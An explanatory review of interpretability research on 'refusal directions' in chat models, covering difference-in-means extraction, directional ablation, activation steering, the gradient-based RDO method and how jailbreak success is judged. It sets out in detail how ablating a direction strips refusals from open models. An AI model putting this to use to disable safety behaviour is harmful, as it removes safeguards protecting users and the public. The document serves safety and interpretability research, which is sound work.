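# Does one direction mediate refusal in language models? Single, multiple and conical refusal directions

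## What is a refusal direction?

Chat models are large language models trained to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The same training teaches them to refuse certain requests, such as for help with a crime, often with a stock phrase like "I cannot". A refusal direction is a direction in the space of a model's internal activations that controls this behaviour. Removing it makes the model refuse fewer harmful requests, and adding it makes the model start to refuse harmless ones. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, reported one such direction in each of 13 open chat models. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, then found several refusal directions in the same model, as well as cones of them.

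### The residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its architecture, the transformer, turns each token into a vector: a list of numbers, hundreds of them in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes the token's own vector. Neither block overwrites what is there. Each adds its output:

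x̃ = x + Attention(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

x(next layer) = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel. Whatever one layer adds to the stream stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it, and the stream itself does no processing. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

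An activation vector is the content of the stream at one layer and one token, for one prompt. A model with 32 layers and a 50-token prompt gives 1,600 activation vectors, counting one per token at the start of each layer. For refusal, the most useful ones are at the end of the prompt. A chat model receives the user's request inside a template that ends with a few fixed tokens marking the start of the assistant's turn. Arditi and colleagues take their activations from these tokens, when the model has processed the whole request but has not begun its reply.

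Although the residual stream is additive, a vector added at one layer does not pass through later layers unchanged. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that every later layer responds non-linearly to the changed input. The architecture therefore does not guarantee what an added vector will do, so interventions on the stream have to be justified by their results.

### Concepts as directions

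The idea that a concept might be a direction is older than chat models. In early word embeddings, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" came out close to "man" minus "woman", as if one fixed vector represented gender. The general idea is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests that training might favour representing concepts as directions because much of a network's arithmetic consists of linear maps, which handle directions with little distortion, and because the network repeatedly rescales its vectors, which preserves their direction better than their length.

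Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has clear counterexamples. Some models represent the days of the week on a circle, and some represent the numbers in an addition problem on a spiral. The weak version is so loose that hardly anything could refute it. Lee and colleagues conclude that claims of linear representation are meaningful only for a specified model, layer, feature and dataset. Experiments on refusal are therefore needed to determine whether it is a direction, even if the hypothesis holds for other features.

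Lee and colleagues also stress the difference between information that is present in a model's activations and information that the model uses. Researchers may be able to tell from an activation vector whether a request is harmful, but this doesn't show that the model uses that information when it replies. To show that it does, they have to change the activations and observe a change in behaviour. In the debate about refusal, a direction "mediates" refusal if it carries the causal influence of the request on whether the model refuses, as tested by interventions.

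Another complication is that a model has to represent far more features than its stream has dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, as summarised in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), networks do this by storing features as overlapping directions. If so, removing one direction will usually also remove a little of some other concepts. Sparse autoencoders are networks used to separate these overlapping features. They rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned features, called latents, each with its own direction in the stream. They have produced large dictionaries of interpretable features, though simpler linear methods often outperform them.

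### The difference-in-means direction

The simplest way to find a refusal direction needs no training at all. Researchers run the model on a set H of harmful requests and a set S of harmless ones, record the activation x(p) for each prompt p at the same layer and token position, average within each set, and subtract:

d = (1/|H|) Σ x(p) over H − (1/|S|) Σ x(p) over S

The result d is the difference-in-means vector. Dividing it by its length gives the unit vector r, which keeps only the direction. Arditi and colleagues used 128 prompts of each kind. Each combination of layer and closing token yields a different d, so the researchers must test these candidates to choose one.

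The refusal direction is computed from averages because individual requests differ in topic, length and wording, and much of that variation cancels out across a hundred prompts. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, also give a formal argument for the mean. They look for the single vector v that, when added to every activation in one set, brings each as close as possible to its partner in the other set. The average squared distance between partners is the scatter of the individual differences around their mean, which v cannot affect, plus the squared distance between that mean and v, so the best v is the mean difference. In their experiments on multiple-choice questions about refusal, a Llama chat model steered with the mean difference gave the answer that matched the target behaviour 90% of the time, compared with 80% for a vector taken from a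 trained classifier and 64% for one from principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation.

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), an earlier study of true and false statements, offers an explanation for the classifier's weakness. A classifier is trained to find the best boundary between two groups. If an unrelated feature overlaps with the truth direction, training tilts the boundary to reduce interference from that feature, and the classifier's direction moves away from the truth direction. In the paper's tests, the difference in means classified statements about as well as the classifier did and had more causal influence on the model's output.

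However, the optimality in Im and Li's theorem concerns distances between activations, not refusal, and the theorem doesn't rule out other directions that control refusal just as well. Harmful and harmless requests differ in ways other than whether the model refuses them, and d includes every such difference that survives averaging. Arditi and colleagues concede that their directions might represent "harm" or "danger", or nothing with a simple name. The term "refusal direction" describes the effect of intervening on the vector.

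### Directional ablation and activation addition

Two interventions carry most of the evidence. Directional ablation removes from an activation whatever lies along r:

x′ = x − (x · r) r

Here x · r is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and it measures how far x extends along r. Activation addition, also called steering, pushes the activation along r by a chosen amount α:

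x′ = x + α r

For example, if the stream has only two dimensions, with activation x = (3, 4) and r = (1, 0), their dot product is 3. Ablation gives (3, 4) − 3 × (1, 0) = (0, 4). Addition with α = 2 gives (5, 4), and subtracting 2r instead gives (1, 4).

A second activation, (−1, 4), shows how the two operations differ. Ablation also turns it into (0, 4), so the two activations become identical and later layers have no way to distinguish them. Addition turns it into (1, 4), still four units from (5, 4). Ablation therefore tests whether the model can refuse without the information that the direction carried. Addition keeps that information and shifts every prompt's activation by the same step, which tests whether the step is enough to produce a refusal.

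Researchers usually ablate at every layer and every token, because a later layer could write the component back if they ablated at only one. They usually add at every token too, but only at the layer d came from, because the residual stream carries the addition forward to later layers. Researchers choose the size of α, and too large a value ruins the model's output. Arditi and colleagues add d at its full length, and Wollschläger and colleagues use that same length for the directions they compare with it. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for a working strength in each model and settled on 100 for one and 2.5 for another, so values of α are hard to compare across models.

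### Comparing two directions

Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors a and b point the same way:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction, −1 if they point in opposite directions and 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal). For (3, 4) and (1, 0) it is 3/5, or 0.6. Ablating a direction doesn't immediately change any component orthogonal to it. In the example, the second coordinate stayed at 4 throughout. We can't tell from the angle how later layers will process the altered vector.

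In a space with thousands of dimensions, unlike in two, almost any two random vectors are nearly orthogonal. With 4,096 dimensions, their cosine is typically within about 0.03 of zero, so even a moderate cosine is evidence that two directions are related. Joad and colleagues report typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 between directions for different kinds of refusal, which is far too high for chance and far too low for the directions to be the same.

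### Measuring what an intervention did

The usual measure of lost refusal is the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the model answers under an intervention, or sometimes the average of a graded score. The term comes from research on jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's refusals. In that research, the number of attempts can distort the rate. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, calculate that a method with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts. The main experiments on refusal directions avoid this problem because Arditi's and Wollschläger's teams generate one reply per request and always pick the most probable next token.

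They do not avoid the problem of the judge. The crudest judge searches each reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts a reply without any of them as a success, even if it is gibberish. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, had a language model grade replies instead. It decides whether the reply is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. With both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is:

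score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal (refused = 1) scores 0. An answer rated 3 and 5 scores (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75. Compared with human ratings of 1,361 replies on a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching overstated success by 0.48 on average, while this evaluator overstated it by 0.01.

Different ways of judging the same replies can produce very different success rates. When Nguyen and colleagues put harmful requests to three models in little-used languages, phrase matching counted 96.0% of the replies as successes, while a judge using StrongREJECT's criteria counted 2.7%. For one of the models, most of the replies they inspected had only translated the request back into English. Changing the judge can also change which model scores higher. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a case in which a rule-based judge gave two models 24% and 40%, and a language-model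 judge gave them 64% and 36%. Even better judges can overcount successes. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), a safety classifier agreed with human raters on 94.8% of 97 replies, but all five of its errors counted a safe reply as a success. It is reasonable to compare two directions tested under the same judge, but most comparisons of rates across studies with different judges are not valid.

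Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request, and its rate is the fraction of harmless prompts refused. Test sets such as XSTest measure it with harmless prompts that look suspicious. Over-refusal is a defect for developers, but it is the intended result in activation addition experiments, because adding a direction that mediates refusal should make the model refuse even harmless requests.

There remains the possibility that an intervention has just broken the model. A broken model does not apologise, so a phrase-matching judge would record a triumph. Researchers guard against this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the model's next-token probabilities before the intervention, P, with those after it, Q:

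KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log [P(t) / Q(t)], summed over all tokens t

The divergence is zero if ablation changes nothing and grows as the two distributions become more different. Suppose a model opens its reply to a harmless question with "Sure" 90% of the time and with something else 10% of the time. If ablation moves the split to 80/20, the divergence is about 0.04 (with natural logarithms), and if it moves the split to 50/50, the divergence is about 0.37. Arditi and colleagues discard any candidate direction whose ablation causes an average divergence of 0.1 or more on harmless prompts. But they measure it only at the last token of the prompt, where the model chooses the first token of its reply, so they could miss damage that appears later in the reply. Wollschläger and colleagues compute the divergence across a span of the reply and include it in the search for the direction.

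### Why the number of directions matters

Wollschläger and colleagues name two practical uses for an account of refusal: monitoring a model while it runs, and training it to withstand attacks. Both depend on how many directions mediate refusal. A monitor that tracks the activation along one direction takes little compute, but if refusal can fail by another route, the monitor may miss that failure. Developers who train a model to keep refusing while someone suppresses one direction may leave it just as vulnerable to suppression of the others.

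The number of refusal directions also affects what researchers can claim to understand, because "one direction mediates refusal" can mean four different things. The existence claim is that a single direction suffices to turn refusal off and on. The uniqueness claim is that no other direction does so. The mechanism claim is that a single process inside the model produces refusals, however many directions can disturb it. The scope claim is that the finding holds for every kind of refusal, from refusing to help with a crime to declining questions too vague to answer. A second working direction would refute the uniqueness claim but not the existence claim. Whether it would also refute the mechanism claim depends on whether the two directions act on the same process, which is much harder to establish.

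## What did the single-direction experiments show?

Arditi and colleagues proposed that one direction mediates refusal after first looking for a refusal "circuit", meaning the neurons and attention heads that produce a refusal. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, their April 2024 forum post previewing the paper, reports that they found only a rough outline of a circuit and learned little from it. They then proposed that many different harmful requests all produce one intermediate feature in the residual stream, and that this feature puts the model into a refusing mode. If so, erasing the feature should block refusal, and injecting it should cause refusal. They published their full tests of both predictions in June 2024.

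### How the team chose a direction

The tests covered 13 open chat models in five families, from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters:

| Family | Developer | Sizes (billions of parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen Chat | Alibaba | 1.8, 7, 14, 72 |
| Yi Chat | 01.AI | 6, 34 |
| Gemma | Google | 2, 7 |
| Llama 2 Chat | Meta | 7, 13, 70 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | Meta | 8, 70 |

In a model with 32 layers and five closing template tokens, the difference-in-means formula gives 160 candidate directions. Arditi and colleagues compared the candidates on a separate set of validation prompts. Instead of generating full replies, they looked at the probability P that the reply would begin with a token that typically opens a refusal in that model, such as "I", and converted it to log-odds:

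s = log [P / (1 − P)]

The score s is zero when P is one half, positive when a refusal is more likely than not, and negative otherwise. The best candidate is the one whose ablation gives the lowest average s on harmful prompts, provided that it passes three filters:

- Adding the candidate must raise the average s on harmless prompts above zero.
- Ablating it must change the model's predictions on harmless prompts only slightly (the limit of 0.1 on the KL divergence).
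- It must come from the first 80% of the layers.

The last filter is there because a direction close to the output might stop refusals merely by preventing the model from producing the word "I". Such a direction would not help explain how the model decides to refuse.

The score depends on a good list of opening tokens. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) point out in *COSMIC* that "I" can also open a helpful reply, and that a refusal can begin with "Here's why I cannot help". Their alternative uses activations instead of output tokens. It picks the candidate direction whose ablation makes activations on harmful prompts most similar to those on harmless prompts, and whose addition does the reverse.

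Arditi's procedure returns one direction per model, no matter how many candidates pass the filters, so "single" in the paper's title can't be based on a count of refusal directions.

### Erasing the direction

For the ablation test, Arditi and colleagues used the 100 harmful instructions in JailbreakBench, which cover ten categories of harm, including fraud, disinformation and privacy violations. They searched each reply for refusal phrases and used Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, to label it safe or unsafe. Ablation made refusals much rarer in all 13 models. In Llama 3 8B, the share of replies with a refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share labelled safe fell from 97% to 15%. At least 14 of the 100 replies after ablation therefore contained no refusal phrase but were still labelled safe. Some of these may have been evasive or useless, so the 1% may understate how often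 the model still declined to help.

Wollschläger's team repeated the test on seven models, six of them newer than the ones Arditi tested. They computed the direction from a larger set of prompts and scored responses with a StrongREJECT grader. The first two columns of figures give the average scores they reported on JailbreakBench, as percentages of the maximum. The last two give accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

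| Model | JailbreakBench, no intervention | JailbreakBench, direction ablated | TruthfulQA, no intervention | TruthfulQA, direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.5 | 78.6 | 55.8 | 47.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.3 | 79.1 | 61.1 | 52.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.9 | 79.7 | 52.8 | 48.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.4 | 53.1 | 46.5 | 42.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 8.4 | 68.5 | 57.2 | 54.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.1 | 69.2 | 63.1 | 58.7 |
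| Qwen 2.5 14B | 4.9 | 76.2 | 70.8 | 63.4 |

The effect is large in every model, though clearly weaker in the smallest Qwen. A score below 100 doesn't necessarily mean that the model still refused some requests, because the grader also marks down vague or unconvincing answers, which small models give more often.

The result also depends on how the direction is removed. Ablation sets the component along r to zero, but harmless prompts usually have a nonzero component along r, so zero may be an abnormal value for the model. A variant called affine concept editing instead sets the component to its average on harmless prompts. Siu and colleagues tried both on Gemma 2 9B, with directions chosen by their own method, and the attack success rate was about 47% with ablation and 78% with the affine variant. A weak result from ablation may therefore be due to how the direction was removed as much as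 to the direction itself.

### Injecting the direction

The forum post describes the reverse test, in which adding the direction made models refuse harmless instructions. The test used 128 instructions from Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests. Gemma 7B declined to list five books about machine learning, saying this would be unethical and potentially harmful. Besides a stock apology, it gave the kind of reason it gives for real refusals. Perhaps the direction represents a judgement that the request is harmful, or perhaps the model began to refuse and then supplied a plausible reason.

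This early version is better evidence that the same direction can both stop and cause refusals. The team had selected each direction only for its ability to stop refusals, so it might have failed to cause them. In the final paper, the first filter keeps only directions that cause refusals, so their success on new harmless prompts is less surprising.

Adding the direction induces refusal less reliably in some large, newer models. Siu and colleagues tested this on 512 harmless prompts, again using a direction they chose from the difference-in-means candidates. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B refused nearly all of them, while Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B refused about 70%. Ablation was still highly effective in the two large models, with attack success rates above 80%, so a direction can be nearly necessary for refusal without always being enough to cause it.

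### Side effects and stated limits

Arditi and colleagues found that ablation changed scores little on three tests unrelated to refusal: MMLU (general knowledge), ARC (school science) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems). Wollschläger and colleagues found the same in their seven models, where the largest drop on any of the three was 2.6 percentage points. These results suggest that ablation does not work by damaging the model in general.

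TruthfulQA is the exception in both studies. In the table above, ablation lowers the score by between 3.0 and 8.3 points. Arditi and colleagues suggest that this test is close to the subject of refusal, since it asks about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation. If so, the drop is part of the same effect, because a model that no longer declines dubious requests may also be more willing to accept a dubious premise. But the direction might equally represent something broader than refusal, such as caution about doubtful statements, and the benchmark scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

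"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" presents its result as an "existence proof" that such a direction exists, not a careful study of how best to extract it. The paper describes its method as reliant on heuristics and probably not optimal. It leaves open whether the finding holds for untested models, particularly larger and proprietary ones. The forum post adds that the team didn't fully understand how the model computes the direction from a harmful request, or how later layers turn it into a refusal.

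The single-direction experiments also leave open what the direction represents. Siu and colleagues used a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) to make models refuse everything, then computed the difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts as usual. Since the models were refusing both kinds of prompt, the subtraction should mostly have cancelled refusal and left the difference in harmfulness. In Llama 3.1 8B, ablating the resulting direction gave an attack success rate 22 percentage points higher than ablating the usual direction. In Qwen 2.5 72B, the rate was 72 points lower, at 17%. The method seems to extract different things in different models, and in some of them the direction may be closer to harm than to refusal.

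### What the two tests can establish

Researchers often call ablation a test of necessity and addition a test of sufficiency. Passing both is good evidence that one direction suffices, and the evidence is strongest for the models and requests in the original study. Finding no such direction in another model would be weak evidence against the claim, since the search may have missed it. Siu and colleagues report that Arditi's selection procedure failed to converge on Gemma 2 27B, but harmful and harmless prompts produce unusually similar activations in that model, so subtracting one from the other leaves only a small difference.

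A direction can pass both the ablation test and the addition test without being the only one that does. For example, a model might refuse whenever the two coordinates of its activation add up to more than 4. If harmful requests give (3, 3) and harmless ones give (0, 0), the difference in means is (3, 3). Ablating this direction turns (3, 3) into (0, 0), and adding it does the reverse, so it passes both tests. The first axis also passes. Ablating it turns (3, 3) into (0, 3), which is below the threshold, and adding a vector of the same length as before (about 4.2) along it turns (0, 0) into (4.2, 0), which is above the threshold. The second axis passes in the same way, although it is orthogonal to the first.

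*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the same point about activation patching, a related method in which researchers replace some of a model's activations and observe the output. It argues that an intervention that changes behaviour on average identifies a way to control that behaviour. To show that it is the only way, researchers must also rule out alternative pathways within a defined class of mechanisms. The paper also argues that average effects do not establish necessity, which concerns what would have happened on a particular input. This second objection applies less to the refusal experiments, because the researchers ran the same prompts with and without the direction and generated the replies without randomness.

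Arditi's procedure did not search for alternatives, and its filters can make a direction look more unusual than it is. When Wollschläger and colleagues applied the procedure to Qwen 2.5 7B, only one candidate could both induce refusal and stay under the limit on side effects. This doesn't show that the direction is unique, because every candidate came from the same subtraction, and the filters were never applied to directions that the subtraction can't produce. With a slightly stricter limit, the procedure might have returned nothing even though a working direction exists. Wollschläger and colleagues later found other working directions by gradient descent.

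The mechanism claim is closest to the team's original hypothesis of a single intermediate feature, and the tests count against some alternatives to it. If a separate process could produce refusals of the same requests without using the direction, the model should still refuse them after ablation, but Llama 3 8B refused almost none. If the direction worked only together with a second signal that harmless requests lack, adding it to those requests would not have caused refusals. However, both tests would give the same results if two separate processes read the same direction, one starting the apology and the other suppressing the answer. Ablation would disable both, and addition would trigger both. In the imaginary model above, a single rule accounts for every refusal even though several directions control it. There can therefore be more mechanisms than working directions, or fewer.

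The forum post also cited principal component analysis of the activations as evidence for a one-dimensional representation. The first component alone separated harmful from harmless prompts, and after a certain layer it coincided with the difference in means. But this shows only that the activations contain information about harmfulness, not how many processes use that information to produce a refusal.

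Both tests used requests chosen for being harmful or harmless. JailbreakBench covers ten categories of harm, so the direction is unlikely to be specific to one, but Joad and colleagues object that the study treats all safety violations as one class and doesn't address whether the result extends beyond safety. Models also decline requests that are too vague or beyond their abilities, and the tests included none of these.

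### How later papers cite the result

Arditi and colleagues presented the paper at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, and it became very influential. In a later comment on the forum post, one of its supervisors counted more than 400 citations and recalled not having thought it was a big deal, because researchers already generally believed that most concepts were single directions. That belief may help explain why many readers took the result in its strongest sense.

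Some papers still treat this as settled. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, published in November 2026, states as established that "the single direction" mediates refusal. Its researchers reuse the method on Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, but instead of sorting prompts by harmfulness, they subtract the average activation for prompts the model answered from the average for prompts it refused. They also check that adding and removing the resulting direction has the intended effects. A study needs those checks to use a refusal direction as a measuring tool, and they support the existence of such a direction in both models. They don't show that it is the only one, as "the single direction" implies.

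Other papers treat the result as a first approximation. In *Minionese*, a study of refusal across 18 languages, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) credit Arditi's team with establishing a single direction and describe Wollschläger's cones as a refinement of that result. Siu and colleagues conclude from the differences between their models that refusal representations are more diverse than earlier work assumed. Joad and colleagues call the single-direction account "incomplete" but accept that the interventions work.

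## How does gradient descent find refusal directions?

Wollschläger and colleagues presented Refusal Direction Optimization (RDO) at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2025. RDO starts from a random vector and uses gradient descent to adjust it until interventions along it have the effects that a refusal direction should have. It can return any direction in the residual stream, whereas Arditi's procedure can only return a difference between two averages.

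The adjustments use gradient descent, the same method that trains language models. The loss is a number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each adjustable number, and every step moves those numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In ordinary training, the adjustable numbers are the model's billions of weights. RDO freezes the weights and adjusts only the coordinates of one vector r, which has 1,536 coordinates in Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 5,120 in Qwen 2.5 14B. Because the weights are frozen, any effect r has on refusal must work through processing the model already had.

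### From two properties to three losses

Wollschläger and colleagues require a refusal direction r to have two properties. The first is monotonic scaling, which means that when αr is added to the activations, the probability of refusal should rise steadily with α and fall when α is negative. The second is surgical ablation, which means that removing the component along r should make the model answer harmful requests it used to refuse, while its behaviour on harmless requests stays normal.

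Gradient descent can't work on these properties directly, because whether a model refused is a yes-or-no verdict on a finished reply. The team therefore chose a target text for each prompt and measured how much probability the model gives it. The measure is cross-entropy (CE). For a prompt p and a target made of T tokens, t₁ to t_T, it is:

CE = −(1/T) Σ log P(t_k | p and the target tokens before t_k), summed over k

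A target token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. Lowering the cross-entropy makes the model more likely to reply with the target.

Surgical ablation leads to two losses. For harmful prompts, the target is the opening of an answer, and the model runs with r ablated:

L(ablation) = CE of the answer, given a harmful prompt, with r ablated

For harmless prompts, ablation should leave the model's predictions as they were. The retain loss is the KL divergence between the intact model's predictions P and the ablated model's predictions Q, averaged over the opening of an ordinary reply:

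L(retain) = average of KL(P‖Q) over the token positions of the reply

Monotonic scaling leads to the third loss, which uses harmless prompts and the opening of a refusal as the target:

L(addition) = CE of the refusal, given a harmless prompt, with αr added at one layer

The addition loss covers only part of the monotonic scaling property it is based on. That property applies to every strength, including negative ones, but the loss uses a single positive α, so training doesn't test whether subtracting r reduces refusal.

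The total loss is a weighted sum, with weights λ that set the importance of each term:

L = λ₁ L(ablation) + λ₂ L(addition) + λ₃ L(retain)

### One training step

Each step starts with a small batch of harmful and harmless prompts and their targets. The frozen model processes the harmful prompts with r ablated. It processes the harmless prompts once with αr added and once with r ablated. Comparing the outputs with the targets, and with the intact model's predictions, gives the total loss. An algorithm called backpropagation then works backwards through the layers to calculate how the loss would change with each coordinate of r. The vector takes a small step of size η against this gradient, and a rescaling returns it to length 1:

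r ← r − η ∇L

r ← r / |r|

The steps repeat until the loss stops improving. The team then runs Arditi's selection procedure on the vectors from the last few steps and keeps the best one.

The gradient can be worked out by hand, which makes it clearer how RDO differs from subtracting averages. Let g be the sensitivity of the loss to one activation x, meaning the rates at which the loss changes with each coordinate of that activation after the intervention. Addition replaces x with x + αr, so this activation contributes αg to the gradient. Ablation replaces x with x − (x · r) r, where r appears twice, and the contribution is:

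−(g · r) x − (x · r) g

The gradient of the addition loss contains only sensitivities, which describe what later layers respond to. The gradient of the ablation loss also contains x, the model's representation of the prompt. The difference-in-means vector is computed from activations alone, without regard to how later layers use them.

The ablation formula also gives the same result for r and −r, because the two minus signs cancel. The ablation and retain losses are therefore the same for both vectors, and only the addition loss shows which one points towards refusal.

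### Which losses are needed?

Wollschläger and colleagues tested the balance between the ablation and addition losses by training directions for Llama 3 8B with different weights on the two, keeping their sum fixed. When each loss had at least a fifth of the total weight, the attack success rate stayed above 80%, whether they ablated or subtracted the direction. Dropping either loss made the results much worse. The lowest success rate, only about 20%, came from ablating a direction trained with the addition loss but not the ablation loss.

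A direction trained to cause refusals is therefore not necessarily one the model needs in order to refuse. The gradients suggest this is because the addition loss rewards any vector that pushes later layers towards a refusal, whether or not harmful requests normally produce activations along it. This is a reason to be cautious about any steering vector that researchers have tested only by adding it to activations.

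The team tested the retain loss on Qwen 2.5 3B by increasing its weight and measuring the attack success rate and the average change on four benchmarks. As the weight rose to four times its usual value, side effects kept shrinking and the success rate fell only slightly. Beyond that, the success rate collapsed. This makes sense because the retain loss is lowest for a direction whose ablation changes nothing, so too much weight favours a useless direction. Several weights did better than the difference in means on both measures.

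Both the ablation and addition losses are needed to find a good refusal direction, at least in Llama 3 8B, while the retain loss mainly controls side effects. The exact loss weights matter little within a wide range, though the team tried each kind of reweighting on only one model.

### Comparison with the difference in means

Wollschläger and colleagues compared the two methods on seven models. They trained r at the layer that the difference-in-means (DIM) direction came from and gave both vectors the same length when adding or subtracting them, so only their directions differed. The table gives average StrongREJECT scores on JailbreakBench, as percentages of the maximum.

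| Model | Ablation, DIM | Ablation, RDO | Subtraction, DIM | Subtraction, RDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 78.6 | 79.9 | 71.2 | 69.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 79.1 | 76.8 | 68.3 | 73.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.7 | 80.3 | 74.1 | 79.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 53.1 | 53.5 | 55.0 | 65.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 68.5 | 67.6 | 54.9 | 54.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 69.2 | 69.3 | 71.0 | 72.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 76.2 | 75.7 | 66.6 | 75.6 |
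| Average | 72.1 | 71.9 | 65.9 | 69.9 |

The methods score almost the same under ablation. The largest gap is 2.3 points, and because the test has only 100 requests, a single reply can change a score by one point.

Under subtraction, RDO scores 4 points higher than the difference in means on average. Most of that gain comes from the smallest and largest Qwen models, and RDO does slightly worse in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 3B. The average advantage is smaller on the two other sets of harmful requests tested, with RDO scoring 72.8 against 72.6 on StrongREJECT's own requests and 64.4 against 63.2 on SORRY-Bench. In Gemma 2 9B, RDO is 4.7 points ahead on JailbreakBench but 7.3 points behind on StrongREJECT. These results give little evidence that RDO is generally better at suppressing refusal. But RDO's training did not include subtraction, so its high scores are good evidence that its directions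 also work in reverse, as monotonic scaling requires.

The team also added each direction while the models answered 128 harmless instructions. Both methods caused refusals in all seven models, and RDO caused slightly more in most of them. They tried a range of strengths for the added direction in Gemma 2 2B and compared refusals of harmful requests with over-refusal on XSTest. At every strength, RDO gave a trade-off at least as good as the difference in means.

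The clearest difference is in side effects. These are the scores on TruthfulQA, the test of common falsehoods on which ablating the difference-in-means direction did the most damage:

| Model | No intervention | DIM ablated | RDO ablated | Share of the drop avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.8 | 47.8 | 51.4 | 45% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.1 | 52.8 | 56.7 | 47% |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 | 56% |
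| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 46.5 | 42.9 | 44.0 | 31% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57.2 | 54.2 | 54.5 | 10% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.1 | 58.7 | 60.0 | 30% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70.8 | 63.4 | 67.9 | 61% |

Wollschläger and colleagues summarise this as a 40% reduction in error, where "error" means the drop from the model's normal score and 40% is the average of the last column. It doesn't mean the models gave 40% fewer wrong answers. In Gemma 2 9B, wrong answers fell from 47.2% to 43.3%, about a twelfth fewer.

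The difference-in-means direction probably includes something besides refusal that matters for TruthfulQA, because ablating it lowers scores more than ablating the RDO direction, even though both suppress refusal equally well. The smaller drop with RDO might be an unavoidable part of losing refusal, or a side effect that the retain loss failed to remove because the harmless training prompts were everyday instructions rather than questions about conspiracies or stereotypes.

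The difference in means had only small side effects on general knowledge, school science and arithmetic, and RDO's are usually even smaller. The team's table of side effects leaves out Qwen 2.5 3B, whose results are less favourable to RDO. According to scores elsewhere in the paper, RDO lowered that model's score by 1.2 points on school science and 1.7 on arithmetic, compared with 0.1 and 0.9 for the difference in means.

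An independent comparison also found little difference between the methods in most models. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) removed single directions from several Qwen models and scored the replies with language-model judges. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the success rate was 65% with the difference in means and 67% with the gradient method. In the newer Qwen 3 models, which reason at length before they answer, the respective rates were 80% and 76% at 1.7 billion parameters and 51% and 52% at 4 billion.

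In Qwen 3 8B, however, the difference in means reached only 7% and the gradient method 23%. Winninger takes such low rates as evidence that one direction is not enough in larger models. But the gradient method's rate was about three times as high in the same model, so a low rate can also mean that the search found a poor direction. The gradient method also takes more compute than the difference in means, which needs only forward runs. Each step has to run the whole model forwards and backwards, and Winninger estimates that the search takes hours on a laptop's graphics card.

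### The shared targets

The main weakness of RDO as evidence is that Wollschläger and colleagues used the difference-in-means direction to produce its target answers and refusals. The answers to harmful prompts are the openings of replies the model gave with that direction ablated, and the refusals of harmless prompts are replies it gave with the direction added. Only the retain targets come from the unmodified model. They wanted targets in each model's own style, since models differ in how they answer and refuse, and they note that they could have generated the answers with any other effective way of suppressing refusal.

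RDO therefore learns to reproduce the effects of the difference-in-means direction. Close imitation would produce about the same scores, so the nearly equal scores under ablation are less impressive than they look. The TruthfulQA results are more informative because no target text covered those questions.

The shared targets also limit what the search can find. Suppose a model had a second refusal mechanism that produced different words, such as a question about the user's intent instead of an apology. A direction that triggered this mechanism would give the apology a low probability, so its addition loss would be high and training would move away from it. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that optimising every direction on the same targets may limit how well the directions capture fully distinct mechanisms. They suggest using more varied targets, or replacing the targets with a reward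 from a judge that decides only whether the model refused.

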